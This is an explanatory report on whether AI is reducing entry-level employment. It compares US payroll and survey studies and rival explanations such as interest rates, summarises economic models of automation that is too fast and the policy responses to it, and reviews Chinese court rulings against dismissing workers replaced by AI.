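Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The gap is the ratio of the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below 1

The more exposed occupations employed about 57% of the age group at the start. The table applies these figures to 1,000 young workers.

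| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Less exposed occupations | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The 120 missing jobs are 19% of 627. Only 63 of the missing jobs existed in 2022 and have since disappeared. The other 57 were never created, so nearly half of the gap depends on the assumption that exposed occupations would otherwise have grown as fast as the rest.

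The comparison can also exaggerate the effect of AI. If someone who can't find a customer service job takes a warehouse job instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group. The comparison may understate the effect too, because the ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023, and AI may since have begun to affect some jobs rated less exposed.

### Why earlier versions gave 13% and 16%

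Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) estimated the decline at 13% in the first version of their study, in August 2025, and at 16% in the November version. Both estimates come from a stricter comparison, between young people in jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same firm. Comparing jobs within a firm removes any decline they all share, such as when a software company stops hiring because its sales have fallen.

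The 19% figure uses the simpler method, so 13%, 16% and 19% are not one rising series. The table separates the two methods. Its middle column covers the most exposed fifth of occupations.

| Data up to | Decline within firms | Simple gap |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | – |
| June 2026 | 5–7% | 19% |

The estimated decline within firms for the most exposed fifth is now much smaller, because the economists improved how they matched job titles to exposure ratings and filled in missing occupations. It is about 5% under the original rules for choosing firms, and could easily be due to chance. Looser rules give a decline of about 7%, which probably isn't due to chance. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth has changed less, and is 11–12%.

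In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The 19% figure is a sound description of what happened at these firms, but the study is weaker evidence about the cause than it looked in 2025, because part of the gap now seems to come from differences between firms.

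### Education and the national surveys

Jobs exposed to AI tend to be graduate jobs, so a poor market for graduates could be mistaken for an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap in growth between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. In the sample that starts in 2021, it fell from 19 points to 6, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

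It isn't clear which figure is better. Language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. If that is why employers need fewer graduates, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason unrelated to AI, the adjustment is right. But a weak graduate market can't be the whole explanation, because employment of young people also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

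The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs relative to the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The table shows employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

| Sector | ADP payrolls | National survey |
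|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −11 | −5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8 | −2 |
| Manufacturing and other goods production | −4 | +6 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |
| All sectors | −13 | −2 |

The two sources agree about banks, consultancies and technology companies. They disagree most about schools, hospitals and government offices, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than others. Part of that difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights respondents. Without the weights, the +25 falls to +11 and the overall gap grows from 2 points to 4.

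Young people turned away by a bank may therefore be finding office work at a hospital. The economists worry that some of the missing jobs have moved to employers outside their sample. If so, AI or some other cause has changed where young people start their careers more than whether they get an office job.

### Unemployment

Studies of the whole labour market find little effect from AI. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale examined how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Writing for Brookings in October 2025, they described the labour market as broadly stable and saw no sign that AI was automating jobs on a large scale.

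A test of this kind would probably miss the decline found in the payroll data. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and just over half of them started in the more exposed occupations. An 11% fall in jobs for those exposed young workers is less than 0.7% of all employment. The Yale finding rules out a general collapse of office work, but people starting out could still face a serious problem.

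In the Anthropic study, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory looked for unemployment instead. They combined the exposure ratings with records of how people use Claude at work, giving automated uses more weight. Claude was doing or helping with far less work than language models could in theory speed up, 33% compared with 94% in computing and mathematical occupations. Unemployment had not clearly risen faster among the most exposed quarter of workers than among workers with no exposure. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it may have missed smaller effects.

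The same study found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in a highly exposed occupation than in 2022, although that result was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. Because the data come from a household survey rather than payrolls, they are useful support for the finding that employers are hiring fewer young people. In July 2026 McCrory reported that newer figures still showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

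*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), also finds no link between exposure to AI and unemployment. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 for the least exposed. Recent graduates have done worse, with 5.6% unemployed in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

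Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had feared that the graduates of 2026 would face their highest unemployment in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates from June to August did not jump compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

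Hiring can fall without unemployment rising, because a graduate who is not hired as an analyst may take a job in a shop, stay with an employer she would have left, or go back to university. Each of these may still leave her worse off.

### Interest rates and over-hiring

The main rival explanations involve events that began before ChatGPT's release. In March 2022 the US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates steeply, which discourages companies from expanding. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. In the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet suggested that higher interest rates could be an alternative explanation for the 16% estimate.

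In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that the decline began earlier. They used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupational group were to be claiming benefits. The risk is normally lower in occupations exposed to AI, such as computing, than in unexposed ones, such as construction. This gap widened during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and began to narrow in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. If AI were steadily displacing workers, the gap should have kept narrowing after the release, but it did not.

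In their analysis, the change closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. When they left the rate out, exposed occupations appeared to suffer a large setback after ChatGPT. When they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the rate than other occupations, that setback disappeared. However, there is only one national interest rate, and it was high during much of the time when AI was spreading, so its apparent effect may reflect other changes from the same years.

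Unemployment insurance records also leave out most of the people in question, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less successful than earlier classes at getting highly exposed jobs, and their difficulties also began before ChatGPT. They were less successful at getting well-paid jobs of any kind, which suggests a wider problem for graduates. However, graduates who entered more exposed occupations earned noticeably more than others before December 2022, and that advantage was about 70% smaller afterwards. These salaries are estimates from a commercial model.

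The payroll data show the same boom and decline. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, roughly complete by November 2022, reversed the boom. Over-hiring can explain those 13 points, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the other 17, because a correction should stop once employment is back to normal. The results also change little when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computing occupations.

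Interest rates have a similar weakness as an explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compares industries within each state, using government payroll records that cover most American employers. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Changes in interest rates could account for up to about a quarter of the relative decline.

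Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the lost jobs have not come back. An industry that used to hire 100 people a year for a young workforce of 1,000 has the same hiring rate if it now hires 88 for a workforce of 880.

Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain by either interest rates or AI. Interest rates had already been rising for eight months, so they don't explain a sudden break. But AI systems could do very little in 2022, as SIEPR points out. Employers might have cut hiring because they expected better systems soon, but Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that casts doubt on this. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do came to expect more automation but did not change their hiring plans.

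In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that causes other than AI explain at least part of the decline before 2024. In their comparison within firms, the decline became notable only in 2024, when AI systems were much more capable and many more firms were using them. Most likely, interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom caused most of the early decline, and AI has contributed since 2024, though how much is still unknown.

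Remote work is another possible explanation for the later years. Junior staff are harder to train when everyone works from home, so employers may have become less willing to hire them. One research team found that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in junior hiring once the team accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran almost the same analysis on the ADP data and got the opposite result. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to occupations where remote work is common.

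The other explanation is a general slowdown in hiring, which the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) describes as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Fewer Americans of all ages are changing jobs. A hiring freeze hurts exposed occupations more at ages 22 to 25 because graduates are just starting work, while many cooks and builders of that age have had jobs since they were 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, so the slowdown is probably not the whole explanation either.

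### Firms that use AI

If AI is replacing junior staff, job losses might show up at the firms that use it. Denmark has the best data for checking this. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and customer support.

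Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had not measurably changed the earnings or hours of the Danish workers who used them. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so strict labour law does not explain the lack of a measurable effect.

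This is strong evidence that, by the end of 2024, chatbots alone had not cut jobs at the firms that adopted them, but it is weaker evidence about AI in general. About 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison workplaces were not free of AI. Firms that adopt AI may also take customers from firms that don't, as in the earlier example of ten firms and their robots, so some of the job losses may be at the non-adopters. And the data end before companies began widely using AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves.

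American studies of firms have produced conflicting results. SIEPR cites one in which firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. Frank and colleagues cite another in which firms that advertised for specialists in generative AI began to employ fewer junior staff than other firms from 2023. Firms that adopt AI early are often growing anyway, which could explain the first result. The firms recruiting AI specialists may be technology companies recovering from over-hiring, which could explain part of the second.

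### What would show that AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't identify the firms in their sample, so they don't know which ones use AI. Ideal data would cover every employer and record each worker's age and occupation each month, along with what the firm uses AI for. Researchers could then see whether young people shut out of exposed jobs at large companies are finding them elsewhere.

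Even with complete records, researchers would face the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI. Economists studying robots got around this by using adoption in Europe to predict adoption in America. A similar study of AI would need some firms to adopt it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their sales or hiring plans. For example, a software supplier might add AI to its products for one group of customers a year before the rest. If junior hiring then fell first at those customers, and in the jobs whose tasks the software took over, interest rates would be very unlikely to be the cause.

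Later data will also help separate the explanations. If over-hiring or interest rates were the main cause, the gap should stop growing and eventually narrow. If AI is the cause, the gap should keep growing as the systems improve, and it should spread to people in their late twenties and thirties. There are already hints of that spread. In the 2021 sample, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds grew about 7 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, although adjusting for education removes most of that difference.

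### Jobs that were never offered

For now, the loss seems to fall on new entrants, as it did when German factories installed robots. Workers already in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs. California may be an exception, as a study cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates there.

This makes protection difficult, because most employment law covers people who already have a job. A dismissed worker can go to court, and Chinese courts have ruled against employers who dismissed people because AI had replaced them. An applicant can't sue over a vacancy that no employer advertised. A union can't register her as the Pacific dockworkers' union registered its members, and an insurer can't top up her wage to its old level. Stricter limits on dismissal could even discourage employers from hiring her. She may need less help than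 a dismissed worker, though, if she finds other work, as most would-be telephone operators did.

A restriction on adoption could keep entry-level jobs open, as New Jersey's gasoline law does, but employers would have to give up what the software saves them. A subsidy for hiring juniors would let employers keep the software. However, each extra job would be expensive, because the government would also subsidize people whom firms would have employed anyway. In the example of 1,000 young workers, a subsidy that closed the gap would support 627 jobs in exposed occupations to gain 120, or about five subsidized jobs for each extra job.

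## Models in which AI is adopted too fast

If employers adopted AI much faster, they might dismiss many existing staff as well as hiring fewer young people. In some economic models published in 2026, displaced workers could then overwhelm the retraining system, or layoffs could deprive other firms of customers. In either case, employers would automate faster or further than is good for the economy as a whole. Unlike the borrowing argument for a temporary tax, these arguments would hold even if displaced workers could borrow freely.

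### A queue for new work

Levy Yeyati fixes the final amount of automation and changes only how quickly it arrives. In the November 2026 version of his model, AI eventually takes over 35% of all work, and employers have adopted a tenth of that at the start. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve:

yearly increase in a = κ × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of the eventual automation that employers have adopted so far, and κ sets the speed of adoption. Adoption starts slowly, is fastest at the halfway point and then slows again. Adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% if κ is 0.3, and 4.4 years if κ is 1. Both paths displace 31.5% of the workforce in total, but the slow path displaces at most 2.6% a year and the fast path almost 9%.

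Displaced workers join a queue of people who are retraining or looking for other work. The number who succeed each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the most that the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. US federal training records suggest a ρ of about 1.26 a year, or nine and a half months per person. When the queue is short, nearly everyone finishes at that rate. As it grows, total completions approach Z and can rise no further, so each person waits longer. Dividing M by U gives the individual rate:

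| ρU/Z | Completion rate, compared with no queue | Average time to finish at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 9.5 months |
| 0.5 | 79% | 12 months |
| 2 | 43% | 22 months |

At a given capacity, the queue in the last row is four times as long as the queue in the row above, but only 2.2 times as many people finish each year.

Workers in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early, and they take it if it is worth more to them than continuing to wait. Waiting becomes less attractive when the queue is longer. It also becomes less attractive when many retrained workers enter the jobs at the end of the queue at once, because this lowers wages there. Shortening the transition from 14.6 years to 4.4 raises the share of displaced workers who leave for good from 8% to 26%, or from about 2.5% of the whole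 workforce to about 8%.

Employers have no reason to consider how a dismissal affects other people in the queue. At the peak of the slow path, one more displaced worker costs those people the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, or about $95,000 at the pay in Levy Yeyati's data. If the worker is displaced five years later, the cost to others is 0.46 years, and discounting accounts for little more than a quarter of the difference. An employer may therefore dismiss someone at the worst moment for a small gain, even though waiting would have been better overall.

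### When the faster path pays

Faster adoption brings productivity gains sooner. The slow path gives up roughly six years' worth of the full gain, before discounting. Levy Yeyati calculates how large the full gain must be for the faster path to be better overall.

Measured by market output, AI must eventually raise labour productivity by 12.0%. (This is a single lasting increase, not a yearly rate.) About 8.1 points of it make up for the lost work of people who leave for good, and 3.8 points for time spent in the queue. The threshold for welfare is lower because people who stop working gain free time. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58% of the lost earnings, a figure from an experiment with job applicants, so only 42% of the first loss counts:

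0.42 × 8.1 + 3.8 ≈ 7.2%

He compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of what AI will add to productivity: 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest is large enough to justify the faster path in terms of welfare, and none is large enough to justify it in terms of output. The two higher estimates come from a 2024 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These estimates may be too low because they predate the wide use of AI agents.

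The thresholds also depend on how many people the system can handle:

| Capacity, % of workforce a year | Leave for good, slow path | Leave for good, fast path | Gain needed, welfare | Gain needed, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | – | – | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63 | 8.0% | 26.0% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 24.4% | 45.3% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66 | – | – | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44 | – | – | 7.6% | 13.6% |

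As capacity falls, the harm added by faster adoption grows at first, but it shrinks when capacity is very scarce because so many people give up even when adoption is slow. Workers do badly at either speed in the last two rows, despite the lower thresholds.

### How much rests on the calibration

Limited capacity determines the direction of the main result, because more concentrated layoffs make a longer queue. The size of the effect depends on numbers that are hard to measure, above all capacity. Levy Yeyati simply sets his benchmark capacity equal to peak displacement on the slow path, which for the United States would mean more than four million people a year. The main federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Most people change jobs without a federal course, so true capacity is far higher, but nobody knows how much higher.

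Only the rise to 26% is a prediction. Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to reproduce the 8%, which comes from a January 2024 survey of displaced workers. In that survey, the share who had left the labour force ranged from 4% of those under 35 to 18% of those aged 55 to 67. A single survey can't show whether those workers had left for good.

Using a different formula for the queue raises the welfare threshold only from 7.2% to 7.4%. The final amount of automation matters more, since the threshold is 3.8% if AI takes over a quarter of all work and 9.9% if it takes over 45%. But more automation should also bring a larger gain. If that gain grows in proportion to automation, then in both cases the faster path is still justified under the higher OECD estimate but not under the lower one.

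More seriously, Levy Yeyati's model omits attrition, so every lost job sends someone into the queue. In the hypothetical occupation of 100,000 workers, stretching the decline from three years to 15 cut dismissals by four-fifths because employers could leave more vacancies unfilled. If employers across the economy could do the same, slow adoption would protect incumbents better than it does in the model, though partly by leaving fewer openings for entrants.

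### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, first released in March 2026) describes a different externality. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

In their model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. Each automated job reduces spending on their products by

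ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, η is the share of lost income that a new job or benefits replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on these firms' products. The loss spreads evenly, so the firm that automated the job bears only ℓ/N of it.

Suppose each automated job saves s, the wage minus the price of the AI. Jobs also become harder to automate as a firm goes on, so the next one costs kα to integrate, where α is the share already automated. A firm deciding alone stops when kα = s − ℓ/N. If all the firms decided together to maximise their joint profits, they would stop earlier, at kα = s − ℓ. A tax of τ per automated job makes a lone firm stop at kα = s − ℓ/N − τ. The tax that brings it to the joint optimum is therefore

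τ = ℓ − ℓ/N = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

For example, seven firms each have 100 jobs that pay $50,000. AI can do a job for $15,000, which saves $35,000. New jobs and benefits replace 30% of lost income, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products, so each automated job destroys 0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $17,500 of sales. The firm responsible loses only $2,500 of that. Each job costs $500 more to integrate than the one before. Acting alone, a firm automates until integration costs $32,500, which happens at 65 jobs. Acting together, the firms would stop at $17,500, or 35 jobs. The tax that closes the gap is $17,500 × 6/7 = $15,000 per automated job. (The proportions come from an illustration in the paper, not from data.)

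The table shows the yearly results for each firm, before any tax, if all seven automate the same number of jobs.

| | No automation | 35 jobs | 65 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in profit | 0 | +$306,000 | +$81,000 |
| Workers' income, including what new jobs and benefits replace | $5.0 million | $3.8 million | $2.7 million |

Owners and workers are both worse off when 65 jobs are automated than when 35 are. Automating 35 is best only for owners. Workers still lose $1.2 million compared with no automation, so a government that gave weight to their income would want a higher tax.

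Even the lower tax doubles the price of the AI, whereas the temporary taxes described earlier added a few percent to the price of a machine. The lower tax would collect $525,000 from each firm, leaving owners worse off than with no tax unless the government returned most of the money.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that several other policies would still leave firms with an incentive to automate too much. Firms could agree to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. A tax on profits takes the same share however much a firm automates, so it doesn't change which level of automation is most profitable. A basic income supports sales, but a firm still saves as much by dismissing one more worker. Retraining does reduce the externality if it leads to jobs, because people who recover their income go on spending. If displaced workers recovered all of their income, the right tax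 on automation would be zero.

### Teams that are hard to rebuild

In that model, automating is profitable for a firm whatever other firms do, so the tax must stay for as long as displaced workers lose income. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes service firms whose best choice depends on what neighbouring firms do. The title refers to an older theory of industrialisation, in which factories become profitable only if many open together, because each factory's workers buy the others' goods.

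Each firm can keep a team of specialists who work with AI, or replace some or all of them with AI paid for by use. A team produces better work, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales, but it must pay the team's salaries even when business is slow. Those salaries also support other local firms, while AI fees leave the region.

A simple example shows how this can trap a town. A team costs $200,000 a year. Before salaries, a firm with a team keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales, and an automated firm keeps 50. Each firm sells $1.05 million a year if the others keep their teams and $950,000 if they automate. Its profits are then:

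| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its team | $535,000 | $465,000 |
| Firm automates | $525,000 | $475,000 |

A firm always does better by doing what its neighbours do. Every firm earns $60,000 more if all keep their teams than if all automate, but once all have automated, a firm that rebuilds its team alone loses $10,000 a year.

A firm that rebuilds a team must also pay to recruit and train specialists and to restore the routines that made them useful. If that costs $300,000, the firm needs five years to recover the money, even if every other firm rebuilds on the same day. It is therefore cheaper to keep teams than to rebuild them. When rebuilding is expensive, Banerjee and Wang find that the best policy depends on how many teams survive. If many survive, it is worth restoring the rest. If fewer survive, the government should preserve those that remain,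 and if very few do, it should let automation finish.

Under one proposal, automated firms would pay firms with teams, much as carmakers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. The payments would cost the government nothing and would end once every firm had a team again.

That holds only if AI does not improve. In the example, both outcomes are possible only while a team adds between 19 and 21 cents to what the firm keeps from each dollar. If better AI pushes that amount below 19 cents, every firm will automate regardless of what its neighbours do. A temporary payment would then not be enough, because firms would dismiss their teams as soon as it stopped.

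### Where the lost spending goes

Both arguments hold only if spending disappears when workers lose their pay. In the basic model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, falling prices offset much of that loss. Firms keep producing the same quantity, and the price falls until customers buy it all. Displaced workers buy less, but everyone else gets more for the same money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count wages and profits in dollars, and acknowledge that this understates the gains to consumers when AI also raises output. The damage would be worse if prices were slow to fall and firms cut production instead.

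Some of the money could also return through profits. If owners in the example of seven firms spent half their profits on these firms' products, each firm would still automate 61 jobs, down from 65, because it would bear only part of the loss it caused. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect owners to buy other things or save. But buying other things gives other firms customers, and when owners save, lower interest rates normally turn the savings into investment or other people's borrowing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this fails when interest rates are already near zero or when workers' losses are permanent. They cite as an early sign of strain that business investment contributed more than consumer spending to US growth in early 2026, but this could equally show spending returning as investment.

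In the regional model, firms pay fees to an AI supplier outside the region. The argument is therefore stronger for a city, or for a country that imports its AI, than for the United States, where much of the money would go to other Americans. Local ownership of the firms doesn't solve the problem, because the fees leave the region whoever owns them.

A government can also replace lost spending directly, through benefits, tax cuts or its own purchases. This would keep up sales without reducing automation or giving up the savings from AI. A fall in demand is therefore a weak reason to restrict AI unless the government can't or won't respond.

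*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models the whole economy and also leaves open whether automation reduces consumption. In this model, automation lowers long-run consumption if few people own the machines, workers lose skills and old equipment becomes obsolete. It raises consumption if ownership is broader and the technology more productive. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be telling evidence that automation reduces consumption, since cheaper production normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to test this.

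### More retraining or slower adoption

In the February 2026 version of his paper, Levy Yeyati rejected slowing technology to protect workers. He recommended that governments build up retraining capacity and then let adoption accelerate. He also claimed that the market always adopts AI too fast, whereas in the November version he claims only that some employers would dismiss people too early.

The later figures support his emphasis on capacity. Doubling capacity lowers the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4%, below even the lower OECD estimate. Under slow adoption, halving capacity triples the share of people who give up to 24.4%, almost as high as under fast adoption with full capacity. Slow adoption therefore offers displaced workers little protection when capacity is low.

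If AI spreads quickly, though, there may not be time to build capacity first. Layoffs peak after about two years on the fast path and five years later on the slow path. If capacity grew by 5% a year, it would be only 12% larger at the fast path's peak, compared with 44% at the slow path's. Levy Yeyati also leaves out what the extra capacity would cost. More training places help only if they lead to jobs, and Sweden's courses did not make up for the losses of its lowest-paid workers.

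Slowing adoption enough would also be hard. The transition takes more than three times as long on the slow path as on the fast one, but the best tax in the borrowing model only lengthened the time to the halfway point from 16 years to 22.

If the aim is to shorten the queue of people looking for work, the charge on dismissals described earlier would be better targeted than a limit on using AI, despite its drawback for entrants. The government could set the charge highest when the queue was longest and lower it as the queue shortened.

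## Chinese court rulings against dismissing workers replaced by AI

In China, an employer that dismisses someone without a lawful reason owes double the ordinary severance pay, which is close to a charge on dismissals. Since December 2025, courts and labour authorities in several cities have published rulings that replacing a worker with AI is not by itself a lawful reason. The rulings don't restrict the adoption of AI, which the government is urging on companies. By the end of 2025, more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

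### Four dismissals

A Beijing man surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company since 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI, and it later dismissed him, arguing that circumstances had changed too much for his contract to continue. L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, reports that an arbitration commission and two courts rejected this argument because the company had chosen to adopt AI, and that Liu won compensation.

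The best-known case comes from Hangzhou. A man surnamed Zhou supervised quality checks on AI language models' answers for 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640). When the models took over the checking, his employer offered him a junior post at 15,000 yuan, a 40% pay cut. He refused, and the company dismissed him, citing restructuring and a reduced need for staff. The company offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Arbitrators and two courts found the dismissal unlawful. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan. Zhou probably received both sums, because the Hangzhou government describes his claim as one for additional compensation.

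A technology company in Guangzhou dismissed its graphic designer, a man surnamed Wei, after deciding that AI could do his work, and paid him about 41,000 yuan. Arbitrators sided with the company, but two courts ordered it to pay him another 35,000 yuan (许, 2026, *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿*). Wei told the court that he would have taken one of the broader design jobs the company still had.

In the newest case, from Yantai in November 2026, a company abolished the post of its cashier, surnamed Kang, after automating its finance system. *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), a local news report from 水母网, says Kang won 78,000 yuan on top of the severance already paid.

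### What counts as a major change

All four employers relied on the same clause. Article 40 of China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss a worker with 30 days' notice, or an extra month's pay, if three things are true:

1. The objective circumstances on which the contract was based have changed greatly.
2. The change makes the contract impossible to perform.
3. The two sides have discussed changing the contract and failed to agree.

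The usual examples of such a change are a relocation or a merger. Chen Shiyuan, the judge who handled Wei's appeal, explained that the change must be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control. A company that installs AI to save money has made an ordinary business decision. In Liu's case, the arbitrators applied this reasoning even though the company had adopted AI to stay competitive.

The employers also struggled to meet the other two conditions. Wei's company still needed designers, and other people still worked in Kang's finance department. Kang's employer had decided before any discussion that Kang was unfit for its vacancies. The Hangzhou court did not consider another job with a 40% pay cut a reasonable offer.

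AI could still meet the test in some future case. Chen, quoted by 赵 (2026) in *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了*, says judges should ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. They should also ask whether the job's function has gone for good and whether training or a transfer could save the contract. Better AI will make some of these conditions easier to meet and others harder. If AI can do everything a designer does, a court will struggle to name another design job for the worker, but the employer will also struggle to argue that it didn't foresee the change.

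Published cases like these guide Chinese judges but don't bind them. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou court called its judgment an "exemplary case" for future rulings. Arbitrators and judges reached opposite conclusions about Wei on the same facts, so a worker who sues still can't be sure of winning.

In Germany, by contrast, the decision to automate can justify a dismissal. According to DW (2026), an employer may dismiss someone whose work AI has taken over if the post has gone permanently, the business decision was reasonable and the employer has no other work to offer them.

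### What employers may still do

Chinese employers can still retrain a worker or move them to another job. The Yantai court warned that a transfer must not be a disguised way of forcing someone out, and must not greatly reduce pay or increase the workload. Employers can also negotiate an exit, let a fixed-term contract run out, or choose not to replace workers who leave.

Large layoffs follow separate rules under Article 41 of the same law. An employer that wants to dismiss at least 20 people, or 10% of its staff, must consult the union or the whole workforce 30 days ahead and report its plan to the labour authorities. Major technological innovation is one of the permitted reasons, provided the employer has first tried changing people's contracts. An employer may therefore find it easier to justify dismissing 20 people because of AI than dismissing one.

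Ordinary severance is one month's pay for each year of service, with a cap for high earners. The table shows what each choice normally costs.

| Employer's choice | Severance, in months' pay per year of service |
|---|---|
| Retrain or transfer the worker | 0 |
| Leave a vacancy unfilled | 0 |
| Let a first fixed-term contract expire | 1 |
| Negotiate an exit | usually 1 or more |
| Carry out a lawful mass layoff | 1 |
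| Dismiss unlawfully | 2 |

The rulings therefore make employers pay for these dismissals, but the amount is often low compared with the saving. Wei's payment in place of notice suggests that he earned about 8,000 yuan a month. The extra 35,000 yuan equals little more than four months of his pay, so if the AI tool was cheap, his employer recovered the penalty within half a year. Zhou's award equals about ten months of his pay. An unlawfully dismissed worker may also ask for the job back, but Zhou, Wei and Kang all claimed money instead, so winning did not restore their jobs.

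### What has happened since

Workers' court victories show how judges read the law, but they are poor evidence about employment. Officials chose these cases as models, and nobody has published a count of how many workers replaced by AI sue, settle or simply leave. No published study compares hiring before and after the rulings.

Labour disputes involving AI and other new technologies increased markedly in 2025, according to a white paper from the Hangzhou court described in 新浪网's *以AI替代为由优化员工合法吗* (2026). Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, says in The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026) that people are far more willing to go to court now that they have a precedent.

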